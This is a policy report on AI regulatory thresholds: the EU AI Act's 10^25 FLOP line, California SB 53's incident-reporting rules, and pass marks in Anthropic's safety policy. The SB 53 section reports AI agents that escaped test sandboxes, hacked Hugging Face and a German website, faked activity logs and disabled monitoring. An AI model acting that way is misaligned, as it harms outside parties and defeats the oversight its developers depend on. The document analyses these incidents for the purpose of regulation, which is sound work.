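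Some developers would prefer to measure something other than compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief science officer on the day of McCandlish's statement, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure and cross each one only when they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss falls whether a developer uses more compute or better algorithms, so a loss limit would catch efficient models that a compute line misses. But Kaplan notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what they know about coding and solving scientific problems. A company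 could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation by 1 January 2027, and the law requires it to consider both evidence about models and existing thresholds. If it proposes 10^25, its report should show which of the two led officials to that figure.

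## The 10^25 compute line in the EU AI Act

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by itself as algorithms and hardware improve, using secondary legislation called a delegated act, whereas California needs a new law to change its compute threshold. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, and *Beyond Training* still listed it as in force in September 2026.

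### How Article 51 works

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials will specify tests for high-impact capabilities later. Until then, classification depends mainly on training compute, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

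A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is under, the developer must keep checking, because fine-tuning and other later training can still push the total over.

The company can contest the presumption when it notifies officials, by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its extra duties continue while officials decide. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. Officials will consider how far the model is above 10^25, and they do not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 therefore has a better chance of avoiding the extra duties each year, as larger and more capable models appear.

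The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article on the December 2023 deal, lists criteria that include the model's size, its training data and its reach, which officials presume to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Keeping training compute at 9.9 × 10^24 operations therefore protects a developer less reliably than keeping a chip just under an export limit protected Nvidia. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

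### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

Compute entered the negotiations late. The same article reports that the parties debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. They also disagreed about whether to have binding rules. The Spanish presidency of the EU Council wanted stricter rules for high-impact models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the provisional deal as close to a compromise the Commission had proposed. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that a draft leaked during the talks already classed every model above 10^25 FLOP as systemic. A threshold that spared nearly every company probably made binding rules easier for the three governments to accept.

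The Commission told journalists that it chose the figure to capture the current generation of frontier models. It also said that lawmakers had not considered whether the figure would cover particular models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It is hard to see how anyone could choose such a figure without considering particular models, though officials may have done that before lawmakers saw the number. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) wrote that, as far as he knew, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded the threshold, which he considered too high.

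Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini Ultra with about 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both, while 10^24 would have included models trained with a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. So 10^25 was the natural power of ten for covering the leading models of 2023 and little else. American officials similarly set their chip limit of 4,800 just low enough to cover the A100.

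The negotiators chose a tenth of the American figure of 10^26, although President Biden's order had set that figure only six weeks earlier and a prominent paper had suggested it that July. They went lower because the Commission wanted to cover existing models, while the American threshold covered only the next generation. This counts against the American figure having been a focal point, since negotiators who wanted a shared threshold would have chosen 10^26.

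### The thresholds that followed

The Act's rules for general-purpose models also needed a lower boundary. Its preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. To turn this into a compute threshold, officials looked at how much compute developers had used to train models of about that size. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the texts, *EU Commission* (2025), shows that officials proposed 10^22 FLOP in their consultation paper and adopted 10^23 in the final guidelines in July 2025.

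A footnote in the guidelines explains that the threshold rose tenfold because officials changed their minds about which small models to look at. Several of the original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and officials decided that such models were unrepresentative. The final list has eight models, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and only one is below 10^23.

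Officials also weakened the number's legal effect. The consultation paper had proposed a presumption that models above the threshold were general-purpose, but the final guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP only as an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose. The change in level still mattered, because the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the new level and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

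A further rule covers companies that modify somebody else's model. A company becomes the legal provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it cannot find out or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead:

| Purpose | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Presume systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | The Act |
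| Indicate a general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | Models with about a billion parameters |
| Modify a systemic-risk model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of 10^25 |
| Modify another general-purpose model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | A third of 10^23 |

Officials chose a fraction because training on the same extra text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. They expected a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but they gave no calculation for choosing a third rather than a fifth or a half. They acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to qualify.

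The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. A company that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it reaches the threshold at a sixth of that amount. Officials calculated the fallback directly from 10^25, so anchoring isn't needed to explain the link between the two numbers. Any mistake in the 10^25 figure also affects the fallback, which will change automatically if the Commission changes that figure.

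### How to measure a model against the threshold

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, commissioned an external study of these questions. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compare two ways to measure training compute. One is the formula based on parameters and training tokens. The other uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

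Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. At 38 percent, it is 9.8 × 10^24, just under. Real training runs typically achieve between 20 and 60 percent of peak speed.

The two methods give similar results when the developer has published enough information. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. When outsiders must guess some inputs, the results can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both results so that officials can investigate if the figures differ.

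The Commission lets developers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.15 × 10^25 to train.

Developers also have some control over what counts toward the total. They must include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download. A company near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. It also doesn't have to count the compute used to train a large "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to a smaller one. Erben and colleagues warn that each of these definitions gives developers a reason to design models that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count.

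The Commission was stricter than the study on how to count compute for combined models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, into one. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which leaves the result under the threshold, though they admit that developers could exploit this. The Commission adds up all ten, which gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the result over the threshold.

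### How many models will cross it

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the forecast is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals.

The forecast starts with the total compute that companies use for AI and assumes that it will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold growth, from a detailed analysis, and 6.3-fold growth, from a historical trend, with the first given three times the weight of the second. The forecast then assumes that 40 percent of the total will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, it divides this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

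In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90 percent of training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train six models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. As total training compute grows several-fold a year and the threshold stays at 10^25, more models pass it each year than the year before.

When Kumar and Manning published the forecast in April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 30 public models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. To reach the median forecast, developers would have to release about 37 more models above 10^25 each year. That seems plausible, since *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a year later that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. But such forecasts are uncertain. Erben and colleagues' own projection for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged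 from 25 to 2,007 models.

The number of models with legal duties will also differ from the number above the threshold. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, and some large models may only make images or video, which might not count as general-purpose. But Kumar and Manning did not count versions that other companies had modified. Their data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller models, so they think their median is probably too low. Outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's training compute, which suggests an error in the other direction, at least for 10^26.

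### Raise it, keep it or replace it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and they would rather have officials examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Officials' time is scarce. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

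The Act's wording also gives some support to a higher figure. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the threshold had grown at that rate since December 2023, it would now be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

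But a model that was dangerous in 2023 does not become safe because somebody has built a better one, so if the aim is to catch a fixed level of ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier for the American threshold, it would now be about 3.7 × 10^23, less than a thousandth of the other figure. Erben and colleagues list the choice of aim among the questions policymakers still have to settle. They note that society may learn to cope with a given capability, which would be a reason to let the threshold rise, but somebody would have to show that society had learned to cope.

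Anthropic's disclosure makes the proposed increase harder to defend, because a European threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Erben and colleagues had assumed in 2025 that compute would continue to grow faster than efficiency. The evidence now favours keeping 10^25, which Anthropic recommends for the United States, as a first filter and excusing weaker models when their developers contest the presumption. The drawback is that each request takes up officials' time.

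Others would replace the fixed figure. Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They estimate that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could plan for. But developers couldn't be sure in advance whether the rule would apply to them. Erben and colleagues add that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. If it announced a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and many of its other models might no longer be covered.

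*Beyond Training* raises a different objection, which applies to both fixed and moving thresholds. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one system might take only 10^24 in another that does more computing each time someone uses it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists alternatives such as benchmark scores, revenue and number of users, though benchmark scores, unlike compute, are not available before training.

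Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. Lawmakers amended the Act that year, according to the European Parliament's since-updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), but they kept the 10^25 threshold. Officials could have reasons other than anchoring to keep it. There are good arguments for both raising and lowering it, and any change would disrupt the plans of companies that have already worked out whether they are covered. Companies had not yet planned around the proposed 10^22 threshold, and officials raised it tenfold within three months.

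### Would avoidance show up in the data?

If developers were holding models back to avoid the extra duties, totals should bunch just below 10^25. The estimates for four well-known models show how difficult this would be to detect:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 to 4.3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 to 4 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 |
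| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 to 10 × 10^25 |

The ranges allow an error of 30 percent for DeepSeek V3 and Llama, whose developers published the necessary details, and a factor of two for the others. Even GPT-4, which the threshold was almost certainly meant to cover, could be right at the threshold. None of the four estimates is just below 10^25, but this can't show whether developers limit compute to avoid the duties, because all four models came out before the duties began in August 2025.

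Even with more models to study, a cluster just below the line would be hard to detect. Suppose that, without the rule, developers would have trained 40 models between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 4.5 of them should fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, but chance would often produce anything from two to seven. Researchers would need to find about nine, twice the expected number, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Measurement error makes the task harder. Outsiders could estimate a model that really took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, so their estimates would spread a real cluster across both sides of the line.

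Notifications alone won't solve the problem, since developers send them only for models above the threshold. But most providers of general-purpose models below it must keep technical documentation about training and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Officials could use those records to compare the compute each developer planned to use with the amount it used. If a company planned 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 9.8 × 10^24, officials would have reason to ask whether it stopped to stay below the threshold, though it might have run short of money.

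Researchers should look especially closely at models that anyone can download, because avoidance, if it occurs, is probably easiest to find there. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from several duties, including documentation, if the model is below 10^25. Above that line, the developer loses those exemptions and takes on the systemic-risk duties as well, so crossing it adds more duties than it would for a company with a closed model. Outsiders can also estimate compute more accurately for open models, at least when the developer says how many tokens it used.

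### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, a developer that ignored the threshold faced no immediate penalty. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This gives developers a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold, so a cluster of models just under it would be more informative if they were planned after that date.

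The AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It expected to hold more of these after August and to use its formal powers when discussions weren't enough. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Companies may learn from these discussions how officials treat a model slightly below 10^25, which the public has no way to learn from them.

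The Commission's use of its power to designate models can show whether officials themselves treat the threshold as sufficient. If they designated an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, other developers would learn that low compute alone does not exempt a model from designation. But if officials examined only models above 10^25 FLOP while equally capable ones appeared below it, they would in practice be using the threshold to decide which models were safe enough to leave alone, a role the Act does not give it.

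## California's incident-reporting thresholds and the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing compromised systems at Hugging Face. A California law, SB 53, already required developers to report certain AI incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told state legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 has more than one threshold, and accounts differ on which one the breach failed to meet.

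### What developers must report

The law calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

| Incident | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's parameters without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results |
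| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. An unsupervised cyberattack that caused $900 million in property damage and hurt nobody would be below both thresholds.

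Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty applies to developers regardless of revenue, but only for models above the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Reporting is voluntary for models below that threshold.

An earlier California State Assembly analysis gives the harm figures as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so legislators later changed the number of people and kept the dollar amount. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments also added the condition of death or bodily injury to the loss-of-control category. Without that condition, the case for treating the Hugging Face breach as reportable would have been much stronger. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so any gap in the definition affects all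 three states.

### Which test left the breach out

If both of the OpenAI models involved had used less than 10^26 operations in training, the compute threshold alone would have put them outside the definition. OpenAI had not released one of them, and a model still in training might be below the threshold even if it would later pass it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe both as frontier models in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, but give no training totals.

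At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for how serious an incident must be. If she meant the compute threshold, her remark conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate, from five months before the law passed, that two public models were already above 10^26. Either way, she was describing the companies in 2025, not the models OpenAI was testing in 2026.

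The harm conditions are easier to check. As Arnold and Llerena point out, three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the breach caused no physical injury and limited financial loss. It therefore couldn't count as a loss of control under SB 53, even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had lost control of its models. A single injury would have met the harm condition in that category, so the figure of 50 people was not the obstacle.

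That leaves deception, the only category with an exception for evaluations. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's own controls. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the wording supports Arnold and Llerena's view that the exception arguably does not apply to the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading would fit a test of whether a model would disable its own monitoring if given the chance.

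They were less sure in July whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. It is therefore easier to argue now that the models deceived OpenAI than it was when Snow spoke.

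Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, that the incident shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more harmful, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. A lawyer on the other side could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. The law also doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as material. Suppose the breach led officials to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by an escaped model from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. Either side could use those numbers, since the risk would be five times as high but still only half a percent.

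Governor Newsom's response suggests that he saw the incident definition as the main gap. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, he asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". A wider definition would not help if the models were below the compute threshold. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state report that followed in November, also recommends broader incident reporting.

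The breach probably fell outside three categories because no one was injured, and outside the fourth because of its condition about catastrophic risk. The 50-person and $1 billion figures matter in that fourth category because they define the risk that must have increased, even though the incident itself doesn't have to cause that much harm. The compute threshold may also have excluded the breach, but outsiders can't tell without the training totals.

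### Whether the threshold shaped conduct

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach, though the reporting threshold did not require it to. This is limited evidence that OpenAI saw its duty as going beyond the threshold, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier and OpenAI may have expected somebody to trace it. OpenAI's disclosure on 20 July that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub is better evidence. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. None of these events triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

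The companies still chose what to reveal. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident the company had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

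The public might have learned even less from a mandatory report than from OpenAI's voluntary account, though state officials would have had a right to be told about the incident. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about them, starting in 2027.

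The evidence that people treat the threshold as sufficient is stronger on the government's side. Snow may only have been stating the law when he answered legislators, who wanted to know why the state had received no report. But a spokesperson for his office went further and defended the gap, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the state should not want to know about this one. The Legislature said in SB 53 that reporting would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. The office can also learn of incidents below the threshold, because the reporting portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* accepts submissions from the public.

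The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the case relies on public nuisance law. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

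A developer can therefore still end up in court over an incident below the reporting threshold, which should discourage companies from treating the threshold as permission. But the risk of a lawsuit may also discourage them from disclosing incidents, since a developer that discovers a similar breach next year before anyone else does will know what happened to OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A reporting duty that covered such breaches would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, at least for companies that obey it.

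A notch explains little here, since no developer plans an accident that injures slightly fewer than 50 people. It could still affect how developers classify incidents, because the developer is the first to judge whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it has an obvious reason to answer no. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed another test case in October, when it found that agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were in internal use, so OpenAI would find it hard to invoke the exception for evaluations. Whether SB 53 required a report would again depend largely on what counts as a material increase in risk.

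### Proposals for a different test

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because it could take effect through "multiple state pathways". SB 1047 would have required incident reports within 72 hours, according to the California Legislature. But it had the same compute threshold as SB 53, plus a test of training cost. If the compute threshold is why SB 53 did not cover the breach, SB 1047 probably would not have covered it either. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, makes the stronger argument that SB 1047's compulsory audits could have pushed companies to prevent such incidents.

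OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach without requiring a minimum number of injuries or amount of damage in dollars. It would apparently leave out the model that posted to GitHub and agents that disabled only OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI seems to have fitted its definition closely to a widely discussed incident, much as American officials fitted their 2026 chip limits to products already on sale.

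Arnold and Llerena would instead ask whether an event would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. An event might qualify if it was unexpected, or if it revealed advanced biological or hacking abilities or a failure of safety measures. Their main argument is that the present law is circular. A developer has to report an incident only if it involved both deception and greater risk, but officials often need details of the incident to judge whether it involved either. If an AI system killed 50 people, the government would very likely learn of it without a report from the developer.

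One objection is that a broad test could overwhelm a state office with minor reports. Arnold and Llerena answer that a short report is a small burden, that companies could combine less urgent incidents into periodic reports, and that lawmakers could keep narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. Because their test is vaguer than a numerical threshold, they want a state agency to have the power to clarify it through regulations.

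Newsom's September order went beyond the definition of an incident. It also asked for advice on placing independent evaluators inside large developers and on requiring a "kill switch", which revived part of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes. The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November:

| | SB 53 now | November recommendations |
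|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Four narrow categories | A broader range |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Who sets safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | None required | Independent testing during training, development and release |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | The state could order one |

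The 48-hour deadline comes from Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), and most of the other details come from the Governor of California's summary. The deadline is stricter than even SB 1047's would have been. Arnold and Llerena had argued that reports of many incidents, including this breach, could wait longer so that developers could focus on containment. As a compromise for cases where fast reporting would interfere with that work, they suggested that developers send a brief notice immediately and a full report later.

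The recommendations would also change which companies face the heavier duties. Under SB 53, a developer with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in research spending does not face them. The auditing group AVERI welcomed a proposal that heavy investment in AI research should be enough to subject a company to these duties, whatever its revenue. Its comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions chosen by his office. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praises the section on incident reporting but adds that a lot depends on the legislation's exact wording.

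None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing its yearly summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. The governor's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If the summary lists few or none of these cases because they fell below the threshold, readers who rely on it could conclude that few serious incidents happened in 2026.

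## Evaluation pass marks in Anthropic's safety policy

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, so companies choose many of the numbers they use to judge their models. Anthropic began doing this voluntarily two years before Newsom signed the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is a frontier safety policy, a company document that sets capability thresholds. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, and the current version contains none of the original testing figures.

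### How a test score triggered a safeguard

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on "AI Safety Levels", which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its models of the time at level 2 (ASL-2), which required security against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 (ASL-3) required enough security that criminals and other non-state groups would be unlikely to steal a model's parameters. Anthropic could also release an ASL-3 model only if experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

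Two capability thresholds triggered ASL-3. The first was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example in making biological weapons, and Anthropic had not yet set a pass mark for it. The second was an early ability to survive and spread without human help. To test for this, Anthropic would give the model tasks that each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to web software or writing a program that spreads between poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. If it passed at least half of the tasks, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before training it further.

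A high score therefore counted against the model, and models could reach the pass mark quite easily. If a model has a one in ten chance of completing a task on any single try, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and so passing the task, is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Anthropic listed five example tasks, so the model would need to pass three, which it would do about 77 percent of the time. Anthropic chose this rule because it thought developers could probably improve such a model easily.

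Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so that its tests would detect the danger before a model reached it. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the training compute that a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in methods. It aimed to set each pass mark at a sixth of the dangerous level on this scale. It promised new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months regardless.

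Suppose danger begins at 600 units, which puts the pass mark at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and next tests it at 396. The model is then well over the pass mark but still a third below the dangerous level. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on knowing where the danger begins.

If a model reached a pass mark before the safeguards were ready, the policy required Anthropic to pause training and investigate. From the beginning, the policy also allowed Anthropic to replace the pass mark with a new test, update the policy and resume training if it found that the old test had been too cautious and the model was not close to ASL-3 risks.

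### What became of the numbers

| | September 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | In force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute that triggers full testing | Fourfold | Fourfold | No figure |
| Time that triggers full testing | 3 months | 6 months | No figure, but a risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| Share of autonomy tasks that triggers ASL-3 | 50 percent | None | None |
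| Safety margin | Sixfold | None | None |

Most of the changes came in the first rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which gives a reason for each. Testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. It had also just missed the old deadline by three days, as Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates. Publicly admitting such a short delay shows that Anthropic took the deadline seriously, even though it responded by relaxing it.

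Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because evaluation science was too immature to determine how large the gap should be. In one area of risk, it had never explicitly designed its tests to provide that margin. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, even though it had originally chosen that interval to be smaller than the margin. This is the policy's clearest example of a number that outlasted part of its justification. Anthropic partly replaced the margin by letting the official responsible for the policy order a shorter interval for a model just below a capability threshold.

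Anthropic dropped the 50 percent mark when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger an alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also decided that the autonomous abilities it had described in 2023 did not require ASL-3. It explained that it had included them to try to set some threshold while it learned more about the threats. The mark was a stopgap, much as 0.05 was a convenience for Fisher, but Anthropic controlled its own policy and could withdraw the mark after 13 months.

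The 2024 version required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule was stricter than anything it replaced. The company also added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, and a new estimate that ASL-3 security would occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

Anthropic loosened the policy twice in 2025, shortly before ASL-3 first applied. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it had models at the level below, arguing that capability thresholds do not naturally come in groups. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that an amateur seeking to build a weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees were capable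 of theft. This is plausible, but the company eased the requirement eight days before it first had to meet it.

### The biological weapons trial

In 2024, Anthropic defined its capability threshold for weapons as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The baseline is what the same people could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023.

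Nobody can safely run that experiment in full, so Anthropic tested planning. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The others could also use one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans, and Anthropic calculated:

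uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13) | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11) | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% (± 13) | 2.53 |

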